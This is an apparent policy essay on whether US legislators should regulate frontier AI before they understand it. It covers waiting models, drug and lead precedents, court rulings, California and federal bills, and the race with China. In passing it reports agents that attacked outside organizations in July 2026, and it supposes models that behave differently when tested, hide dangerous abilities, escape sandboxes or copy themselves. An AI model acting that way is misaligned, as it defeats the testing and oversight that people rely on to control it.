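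In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a regulator who commits to a fixed rule before learning how safety research works loses little in the cases tested, unless safety work also makes AI more capable. The best rules that take computing power only from customers cut the risk from 75 percent to 51, or from 25 percent to 14 under a less gloomy starting assumption. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and a legislator who thinks the true figure is near zero has no reason to accept such a rule. But for someone who already believes that the danger is large, uncertainty about the remedy need not be a strong reason to wait.

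### When waiting is the better choice

In these models, the case for waiting depends on whether people learn faster than harm develops. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a text with exercises on climate policy, explains that waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favor early action. The same reasoning applies to AI, where both learning and change are fast. Researchers found out more about misbehaving agents in the second half of 2026 than in the several years before, but the systems changed just as quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that regulators, legislatures and courts might lag behind a rapid acceleration.

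The argument for waiting because we don't know the risks is strongest for everyday uses of AI whose harms show up early and which people can stop. If a company's chatbot gives bad advice about tax returns, somebody will notice, and a regulator who had tried to predict the problem would probably have been wrong. The argument also holds against expensive rules that would be hard to repeal and that nobody has good reason to think would work. A permanent ban on all large models would need much stronger evidence than anyone has now, unless one thinks catastrophe is fairly likely.

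The argument for waiting fails for catastrophic risks if the legislator bases it only on uncertainty. He also needs a reason to believe that a warning would come first and Congress would respond to it, that the probability of catastrophe is tiny, or that the proposed rule would not help. Any of these could be true. The incidents of July 2026 give some reason to hope for a warning, since agents misbehaved in ways people could detect before they did great damage. But models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, and a system able to take control would have a motive to hide that ability.

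The inference from not knowing to waiting is weakest as an objection to rules that produce knowledge, such as duties to report accidents or to let outsiders test models. If a disaster in the worked example would cost 40 times as much as regulation, then with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.2, waiting costs 0.88*C* on average, so Congress is right to wait. If reporting and testing halved the chance that disaster came before the truth was known, the average cost of waiting would fall to 0.49*C*. Congress should therefore pay up to 0.39*C*, more than a third of the cost of full regulation, for measures whose only purpose is to make waiting safer. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, reaches a similar position, arguing that anybody who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to make radical efforts to keep their options open.

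## How well a technology must be understood before it is regulated

In September 2026 a reporter asked Rep. Ralph Norman of South Carolina whether Congress should act on AI before the end of the year. "It's too complex a subject," he answered. "You've got to understand it." Prior reported that Rep. Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican, also thought it was a mistake to assume that Congress "has the expertise to tell an emerging technology" which way to go.

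Norman's objection is about legislators' competence, since he did not think the danger was a hoax. It differs from the argument for waiting, which depends on learning something later, because legislators who don't understand AI could write a bad law in any year.

Norman's remark is reasonable as an answer about a deadline, because the House was finishing its last week in Washington before the midterms. To make it a complete general rule, he would need to say who has to understand AI and what they have to understand about it.

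### Who has to understand what

A person can know what makes a product work, how it behaves in given conditions, or what harm it does. Legislators, the agency that carries out a law and the company that makes the product need different amounts of this knowledge.

Congress usually regulates technologies with very little understanding of how they work. Few of the members who voted for the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 could have explained how a reactor core melts. The act required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and left the regulator to hire people who could work out what that meant. To vote sensibly on such a law, a member needs to know which harm it is meant to prevent, whether anybody can find out how to prevent it, and what powers they would need. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the Colorado Democrat applying this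 model to AI. The United States regulates nuclear weapons, he said, and "we have regulations before an airplane can go into service."

Delegating to an agency doesn't help if the agency doesn't understand the product either. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX and did not fully understand how a new flight control system could force the plane's nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Patronis's worry therefore applies at least as much to a future AI regulator as to Congress.

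The US government's closest equivalent to an expert AI agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Rep. Jay Obernolte that would establish the office in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legislator who thinks the government lacks expertise has a good reason to vote for the bill. Congress is partly responsible for its own lack of expertise, because in 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed scientists to advise members.

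Advocates of regulation make the same complaint about ignorance. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that members of Congress, like the public, lack "meaningful insight" into what the companies' models can do, and concluded that Congress should require independent evaluations of advanced models. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes one of its chairs, the California Democrat George Whitesides, as saying that recent incidents had "underscored the need for Congress to better understand these risks". The caucus plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief members after serious incidents, and to draft and endorse bills.

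Patronis still said that AI needs "some oversight" and "a kill switch", and he suggested repealing Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Requiring a kill switch would mean regulating how developers build their systems. Repealing Section 230 would leave more decisions to judges and juries, who know no more about AI than Congress does but can examine a harm that has already happened. Repeal might not change much, because Section 230 probably does not protect a company from liability for text that its own chatbot wrote.

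### Medicines that nobody could explain

Regulators can assess a medicine without knowing how it works. Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to prove with well-controlled studies that a new drug is effective as well as safe, but they don't have to prove how it works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it steadies a patient's mood. Surgeons have used general anesthetics since the 1840s without a full explanation of how they cause unconsciousness. Aspirin had been on sale for about seventy years before the British pharmacologist John Vane discovered its main mechanism in 1971.

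Regulators can also restrict a drug without knowing how it does harm. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve it because the company's evidence of safety was poor. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia noticed that women who had taken it were giving birth to children with missing or shortened limbs. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women. Researchers in Japan did not identify the protein through which it damages an embryo until 2010. By then the FDA had made two sound decisions, first refusing the drug and later approving it with restrictions, based only on evidence of how it behaved and what harm it did.

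If Norman meant that somebody must be able to explain how an AI model works inside, he was asking for more than the law requires of a medicine. But the comparison is not enough to justify regulation, because an AI regulator lacks the stable product that the FDA had. A pill contains the same molecule in a trial as in a pharmacy, whereas developers replace their AI models every few months, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

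Rare events are a problem for both drug trials and AI tests. By the rule of thumb used earlier, if none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a given side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about one in a thousand. This is one reason the FDA keeps collecting reports after approving a drug. An AI model that passed 3,000 realistic tests and then carried out 100 million tasks a day might still misbehave 100,000 times a day. No trial can measure the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Testers can only look for behavior that might lead there, such as escaping from a sandbox, and somebody has to judge how much that behavior matters.

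### Easy to control or easy to understand

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, industry and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in gasoline. Refineries and car makers had designed fuel and engines around the additive, so removing it meant changing both.

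Norman's rule deals with only half of this problem. Congress may well regulate the wrong thing if it acts before it understands AI's effects, but by the time it understands them, it may no longer be able to do much. Collingridge doubted that anyone could predict a technology's social effects, so he recommended decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, rather than better forecasting. This advice counts against letting hospitals or armies become dependent on an AI system that they can't replace, and equally against passing a detailed statute that Congress would find hard to amend.

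A technology's effects are often hard to foresee when it is new, and the technology is often hard to control once it is widely used, but there are exceptions to both. Public health experts warned about leaded gasoline in the 1920s, when it was new. Governments phased out the refrigerants that destroy the ozone layer decades after industry had come to rely on them. With AI, controlling a model once it is widely used depends partly on whether the developer has kept its weights private.

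The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by more than 100 experts, calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". According to the 2026 edition, AI's capabilities change quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried about effects that build up over decades as people come to depend on a technology. The problem can be worse with AI, because a new ability may appear in a single model release, before anyone has come to depend on it or had time to study it.

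The same edition, published in February 2026, also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in real use. The accidents that summer illustrated the gap. The report recommends no particular law, and a skeptic and an advocate can both accept what it says about the dilemma. They disagree about which of the two mistakes is more likely and which would do more damage.

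### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Some researchers think that calls for more evidence can do harm. In "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is irreplaceable in making policy, but they object to requiring so much of it before regulating that legislators systematically neglect some risks. They argue that the evidence that reaches policymakers is a biased sample, because companies choose what to disclose about their own systems, researchers study effects that are easy to measure, and there is more evidence of harms that have happened before than of harms that have not.

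They add that industries have used this demand to buy time, as tobacco companies did around 1965 and fossil fuel companies did around 1985. In their view, a government that wants evidence-based AI policy should begin with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that seven jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union and China, could all do more to meet them.

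Anthropic's redactions to METR's study support the point about disclosure. But the tobacco comparison does not show that governments should act when the evidence is weak. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reported, on the basis of thousands of studies, that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were denying strong evidence. Their conduct is a good reason to distrust an industry that asks for more research.

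In "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy" (*Science*, July 2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 colleagues take a more favorable view of evidence-based policy. They want scientific understanding and systematic analysis to guide legislation, and they warn against policy that follows hype. A legislator could quote those points to justify doing nothing, but Bommasani and colleagues also want policy to speed up the production of evidence. For example, it could encourage companies to evaluate models before release, require more transparency, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers who test models without the company's permission.

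The two papers therefore recommend many of the same laws. They disagree about what to do when evidence about a serious risk is thin and likely to stay thin. Casper and his colleagues worry more about the risks that a high standard of evidence would exclude, while Bommasani and his colleagues worry more about laws with no sound basis. Neither paper supports refusing to collect the evidence. Arvind Narayanan, whose essay "AI as Normal Technology" is popular with skeptics, was one of Bommasani's co-authors.

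### How much evidence US law demands

Under American case law, how much a government must know before it regulates depends mainly on whether an agency or a legislature is acting, and on what the legislature told the agency to do.

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high doses. The agency assumed that no dose was safe, so it set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the rule. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, said that the agency first had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had delegated too much of its power to the agency.

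Stevens let the agency act without certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. He thought a reasonable person might well call a one-in-a-thousand risk of death significant, but not a one-in-a-billion risk. A legislator who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills everybody therefore already puts the risk at the level Stevens used as an example of a significant one. But an agency under the same statute would need substantial evidence for that number, and experts' gut feelings might not be enough.

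Skeptics can cite the case as support for a high standard, but it also shows that such a standard can harm people by delaying regulation. The agency gathered more evidence and imposed the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that between 30 and 490 workers would eventually die of leukemia because of the higher exposures during the delay.

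Four years before the Benzene case, a federal appeals court had allowed much more precaution. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged an order by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reduce the lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the agency control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the companies argued that this required proof of actual harm. The court upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that people can be in danger before anyone has been hurt, and that a small chance of a great harm may justify action just as a large chance of a smaller harm may. "Awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation," he wrote. He added that the agency could not act on hunches or wild guesses.

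Much of the proof came after the regulation. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that Americans' average blood lead level had fallen by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded gasoline. Reducing the lead was also an experiment, and scientists learned more from it than they could have from another four years of argument. This is one favorable case, though, and no one would remember the result of a precautionary rule against something harmless.

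The two decisions don't contradict each other, because they interpret different statutes. When Congress writes a law, it decides how much an agency must know before it can regulate. A legislator who fears that an AI regulator would act on speculation could ask for a law that requires it to find a significant risk first, while one who fears that proof would come too late could ask for wording like that of the Clean Air Act.

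The courts demand far less from Congress itself. *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) concerned a law that required some satellite television systems in apartment buildings to get a local franchise and exempted others. The companies called this arbitrary, but the Supreme Court upheld the law without asking what evidence Congress had. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

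That standard applies to ordinary economic regulation. Courts are stricter when a law limits a fundamental right, and forced disclosure can raise a free speech problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. An AI company could try the same free speech argument against some reporting duties. *Beach* also establishes only what the Constitution permits. Norman might say that if courts will not check whether Congress understood what it was doing, members ought to be more careful themselves. He still has to defend his rule as a matter of prudence.

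### Which laws need the most knowledge

A legislator who says AI is too complex to regulate should specify which kind of regulation he means. The table ranks six kinds of law roughly by how much someone in government must know for the law to do more good than harm. Several proposals combine more than one kind.

| Kind of law | What the government has to know | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|---|
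| Disclosure | Which companies to cover and what to ask them | SB 53, Obernolte–Trahan |
| Incident reporting | Which events count as incidents | SB 1047, SB 53, Obernolte–Trahan |
| Testing | What a test measures, and whether its results apply outside the test | Hawley–Blumenthal |
| Shutdown powers | Whether the shutdown would work, and when to order it | SB 1047, Lieu–Moran |
| Licensing | How much evidence of safety is enough for release | The Senate draft comes close |
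| Bans | Which systems to forbid, and whether the harm avoided exceeds the benefit lost | Sanders–Casar |

The bottom of the order is open to dispute. Congress could forbid superintelligence without knowing how to build it, and supporters of a ban argue that the best reason for one is that we don't know how to control such a system. Congress would need to know the stakes and define superintelligence precisely enough for a company to know whether it is about to break the law. Shutdown powers can also be simpler than testing. Engineers know how to cut the power to a data center, although they may not know how to stop a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

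California's legislature has passed both a demanding AI bill and an easier one. The demanding one, SB 1047, passed in 2024 and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Developers, and later courts, would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable when there was no agreed way to measure it.

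Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that singling out the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or for important decisions. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading, but he rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting.

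Newsom objected mainly that legislators had used size as a stand-in for danger without knowing how well it would work. Events since then have given both sides some support. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned nearly as well as the best American models despite using far less computing power than the bill's threshold. But the models that attacked outside organizations in July 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of company the bill was meant to regulate.

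After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. The group's three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, later joined Bommasani in writing the *Science* article. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and in September Newsom signed SB 53, which enacts most of these measures. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 does not require a shutdown switch or outside audit, or let the state stop a release.

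SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Newsom had criticized, and added a revenue test of $500 million a year for its main duties. Such thresholds are easier to defend in a disclosure law, because a badly drawn line leads to some missing or unnecessary paperwork but does not keep a safe model off the market. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes two more laws that Newsom has since signed. SB 813 provides for state-designated organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029, but neither law requires a kill switch.

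### The federal bills of 2026

The broadest bipartisan proposal in Congress resembles SB 53 with audits added. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 as part of a wider plan called the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The duties increase with the size of the developer. They include model cards (short public descriptions of a model and its limits), risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research and development. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said it would reach only a "handful of companies".

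The bill would also override some state laws for three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the sponsors narrowed the override to the catastrophic risks the bill covers, which won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. As introduced in September 2025, it would bar developers from releasing an advanced system without taking part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to take the tests but not reach a particular score, so the government would not need to know in advance which score was safe. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

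The two parts of Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act require different amounts of knowledge. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and they should understand those systems better than anyone else. The secretary of homeland security could also order a shutdown of a system able to cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Because a late order might be useless, the secretary would have to judge quickly, and probably from the developer's own information, whether the danger justified the expense of cutting off every customer.

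Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, go furthest. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on September 23 that their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Norman's objection is strongest against this proposal. No one has an agreed test for whether a system still in training will turn out to be superintelligent, so the department would have to rely on a stand-in such as computing power, which has the weakness Newsom found in SB 1047. Supporters can answer that the department would exist to work out where to draw the line. They can also argue that drawing it too early would be a smaller mistake than drawing it too late, though anyone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will not agree.

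Skeptical Republicans also helped to write two other proposals. Rep. Mike Lawler of New York and the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards that let an organization identify the AI agents on its network, monitor them and cut them off. In the Senate, Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care". According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models. Senators need little understanding of AI to vote for a duty of care, because the commerce secretary and the courts would have to work out which steps are reasonable.

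None of these bills had got far by the time the House was preparing to leave for the midterms. The Obernolte–Trahan bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had pushed for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing leaders for a vote on theirs (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

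The Senate talks stalled too. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until the lame duck session after the election. "I'm frustrated by that," he said. Democrats then won the Senate. Cantwell, who would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee, had published her own framework in October, which gave the federal government a role in testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026). When Whitesides and his colleagues launched their caucus on November 19, they were still looking for legislation to bring to the House floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

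### Do laws that gather information escape the objection?

If the problem is that legislators don't understand AI, a law requiring companies to disclose what they know seems to be the solution. Aviation offers a precedent. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses and mistakes. Setting it up didn't require a theory of why planes crash, and investigators have used the reports to find hazards that no one had thought to look for. Doctors identified thalidomide's effects in a similar way, by noticing the same rare deformity again and again.

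A skeptic can answer that incident reports are useful only to people who can interpret them. Suppose companies file 10,000 reports a year and ten describe the early signs of a disaster. An agency that recognizes 90 percent of the serious cases but wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones will pick out about 509 reports, of which only nine matter. Experts could work through 509 reports, but an agency without experts would either be overwhelmed or raise false alarms.

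The law also has to specify what companies must measure, and legislators may choose badly. If Congress had written a disclosure law around models' written reasoning in 2025, companies would now be reporting on something that has become less informative. Worse, a company that has passed every required test can present its model as officially safe. Newsom worried that a law on large models could create a false sense of security, and that worry applies at least as strongly to tests that a model may recognize as tests.

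These are good reasons to let an agency revise the questions and to pay for staff who can read the answers, but not to leave the information with the companies. Without a reporting law, the nine serious cases would still happen, and the agency would probably not hear of them. OpenAI and Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, but as ARI points out in its letter, voluntary disclosure reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

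Skeptics also make the political argument that a law to gather information rarely stays limited to that. An agency that collects reports will want the power to act on them, and its supporters may have intended this all along. Trahan told an audience in September that her own bill should "just be the start". A legislator who would accept disclosure but fears licensing can reasonably hesitate at that. He could ask for an expiry date, or for wording that denies the agency any power to block a model. Congress would then have to vote again before going further, and members who had read a few years of incident reports would find it harder to argue that the subject was too complex to understand.

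## The cost of acting too early: competition with China, lost innovation and self-regulation

Rep. Jodey Arrington, a Texas Republican, argues that the United States should not be too careful with AI because it is in a race with China. "Zero risk means we lose," he told the Texas Tribune Festival on September 26, 2026. He also thinks the country should start by favoring innovation over caution (Foxhall and Dey, 2026, *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*).

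If Arrington is right, the cost of regulating (*C* in the earlier worked example) includes the cost of falling behind China, and waiting looks cheap by comparison. His argument needs three claims to be true:

1. Rules would slow American developers by enough to matter.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down too, so they would catch up.
3. Being overtaken would be worse than the danger the rules reduce.

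Almost nobody in Congress is asking for zero risk. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence comes closest, and Arrington himself said that "managing the risk responsibly" was "right on". Speaker Johnson's objection to a moratorium is serious, but it also addresses something that most of the bills before Congress don't contain. He told CNN that the country could not have a moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

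### How much would rules slow American developers?

The least burdensome rules seem to have delayed developers very little. California's SB 53 has applied to the largest developers since January 2026, and in October METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic might have moved slightly faster without the law, but any slowdown was small compared with the acceleration.

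Rules meant to slow development would have greater downsides. In November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the idea in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, the wait postponed superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

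Gould and Bostock consider a four-month delay disappointingly short, but Arrington might think it long. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a four-month delay would erase between a third and two thirds of that lead if China did not slow down too. Legislators who worry about China therefore have a reasonable case against a unilateral speed limit, but not against the reporting and testing duties that make up most of the federal bills.

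### Would China gain?

At the same festival Chris Hyams, the former chief executive of the job site Indeed, said the United States does not have to choose between regulating AI and beating China. He said China regulates the use of AI tightly, and many of its innovations are based on American models because the United States has far more computing power. He argued that if the United States slowed down, China would too, like a water skier behind a motorboat.

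Hyams is right that China regulates AI, but its main rules address different concerns from those of American safety advocates. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering certain services to the public, and they prohibit politically unacceptable content. They exempt research and development that companies don't offer to the public. An American law on training frontier models could therefore impose duties that Chinese developers don't have. Still, Chinese companies have advanced quickly under a system that checks products before release, which counts against the claim that any such check is ruinous.

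There is also some evidence for Hyams's comparison to a water skier. One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but if it is true, these companies were learning a good deal from an American model. In November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that Chinese models might drop as much as nine months behind their competitors, and connected this to a crackdown on distillation, American export controls and problems with Chinese chips. If Chinese developers are slowing because they can no longer copy American models, Hyams's comparison becomes more plausible. But export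 controls would slow even a Chinese industry that copied nothing, so a slowdown alone would not show that China depends on copying.

Other figures, however, show the gap narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). One Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, reached the top of a ranking for coding by AI agents, which would be hard for a developer that only copied. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, though China Daily is a state newspaper and has an incentive to report a small gap.

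A shrinking percentage gap in test scores doesn't necessarily mean that China is fewer months behind. Suppose the best American model scores 80, 90 and 95 on a test at six-month intervals, and the best Chinese model is always six months behind. The gap falls from ten points to five, although China has gained no time, because it is harder to add points near the top of the scale. A lead measured in months is more useful to a legislator deciding how long the United States can slow down.

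The boat comparison probably holds for a short slowdown but not a long one. Chinese developers have their own researchers, and publicly available American research would keep helping them for a while even if the leading companies stopped. Some advocates of slowing down accept this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China. Arrington would call that naive. He doesn't trust China, and he told the festival that United Nations-style governance of AI would be "disastrous".

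Congress can also slow China's AI development directly. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the China argument by calling on Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. A legislator who wants more room for safety rules could vote for those bills first.

### What losing would mean

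Sen. Ted Cruz has made the race argument candidly. On his podcast in 2025, he asked Elon Musk how likely machines were to take over, and Musk said "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within ten years. Cruz replied that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese," according to Tribune News Service's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*. He was joking, but the remark shows that someone can oppose regulation without disputing Musk's estimate. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, objected that if either country builds something that leads to catastrophe, "we're in the same boat."

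Cruz's preference makes sense if the danger is that a government will use AI as a weapon, but much less if the danger is that nobody will control the AI, because then it hardly matters which country built it.

Legislators can weigh the risk of an AI catastrophe against the risk that China builds advanced AI first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI built in a hurry has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, AI built carefully has a 5 percent chance, and China always hurries. If the United States hurries too, China is first 10 percent of the time, and the overall risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. If the United States is careful, China is first 30 percent of the time, and the overall risk is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 percent. Being careful lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3.5 points but raises the chance that China is first by 20 points. Hurrying is the better choice only if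 China being first is more than 17.5 percent as bad as the catastrophe.

Few people would consider it that bad compared with human extinction. But if both risks were ten times smaller, the threshold would fall to 1.75 percent, and Arrington could meet it more easily. The race argument therefore depends on an estimate of the danger, which its supporters rarely give.

### The internet as a model

Besides competition with China, legislators worry that regulation would prevent new inventions. Their favorite precedent is the internet. In *Rules of the Road for Artificial Intelligence*, Thune (2023), the South Dakota Republican who now leads the Senate, called America's "light-touch approach" to the internet a good model for AI. He credited that approach with much of the internet's rapid growth and warned that the European Union's "heavy-handed" rules risked stifling innovation just as it was getting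 started.

American internet companies came to dominate the world, and light regulation plausibly helped. But the United States also had deep venture capital markets, a huge domestic market with one main language, and a network that the government had paid to develop. Light regulation also included an important law written in the companies' favor, Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. Congress later found this approach hard to revise, and members were still arguing over a general privacy law 25 years later.

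The comparison works best for ordinary AI products, whose faults people can find and fix as they did with websites. Thune never used it to oppose all regulation. His 2023 column promoted a bill that would have required oversight of AI in areas such as health care and critical infrastructure. Cruz opposed a similar Thune bill the following year. In September 2026 Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*).

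### What Europe's privacy law cost

Thune's fear about European rules can be checked against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and limits what companies may do with personal data. In "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (2022), the economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

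Many of the apps that left had few users, so losing them mattered less than losing the new apps that were never made. Nobody can tell beforehand which app will be a hit, so when half as many people try, some hits never get made. The economists modeled the market to estimate this loss and concluded that in the long run the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

That is a large loss, and advocates of regulation should take it seriously. But the study relies heavily on timing, because the law applied to any app offered to Europeans, which left few unaffected apps for comparison. It also didn't measure the value of the privacy people gained, so we can't use it to judge whether the law was worth having.

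The figure doesn't transfer easily to frontier AI. The GDPR applied to a hobbyist with a flashlight app as well as to Google, and the burden was heaviest for those with little revenue. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would apply to only a handful of companies. Kahn (2026) noted in *Fortune* in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. A safety law that cost the company $100 million a year would take about 0.15 percent of that. The lesson for legislators is to exempt small developers and to be wary of extending rules written for frontier models to everyone who builds on them.

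David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Airlines are an obvious example, but they show only that an industry can grow under regulation, since nobody knows how large the airline industry would be without it.

### Can the companies police themselves?

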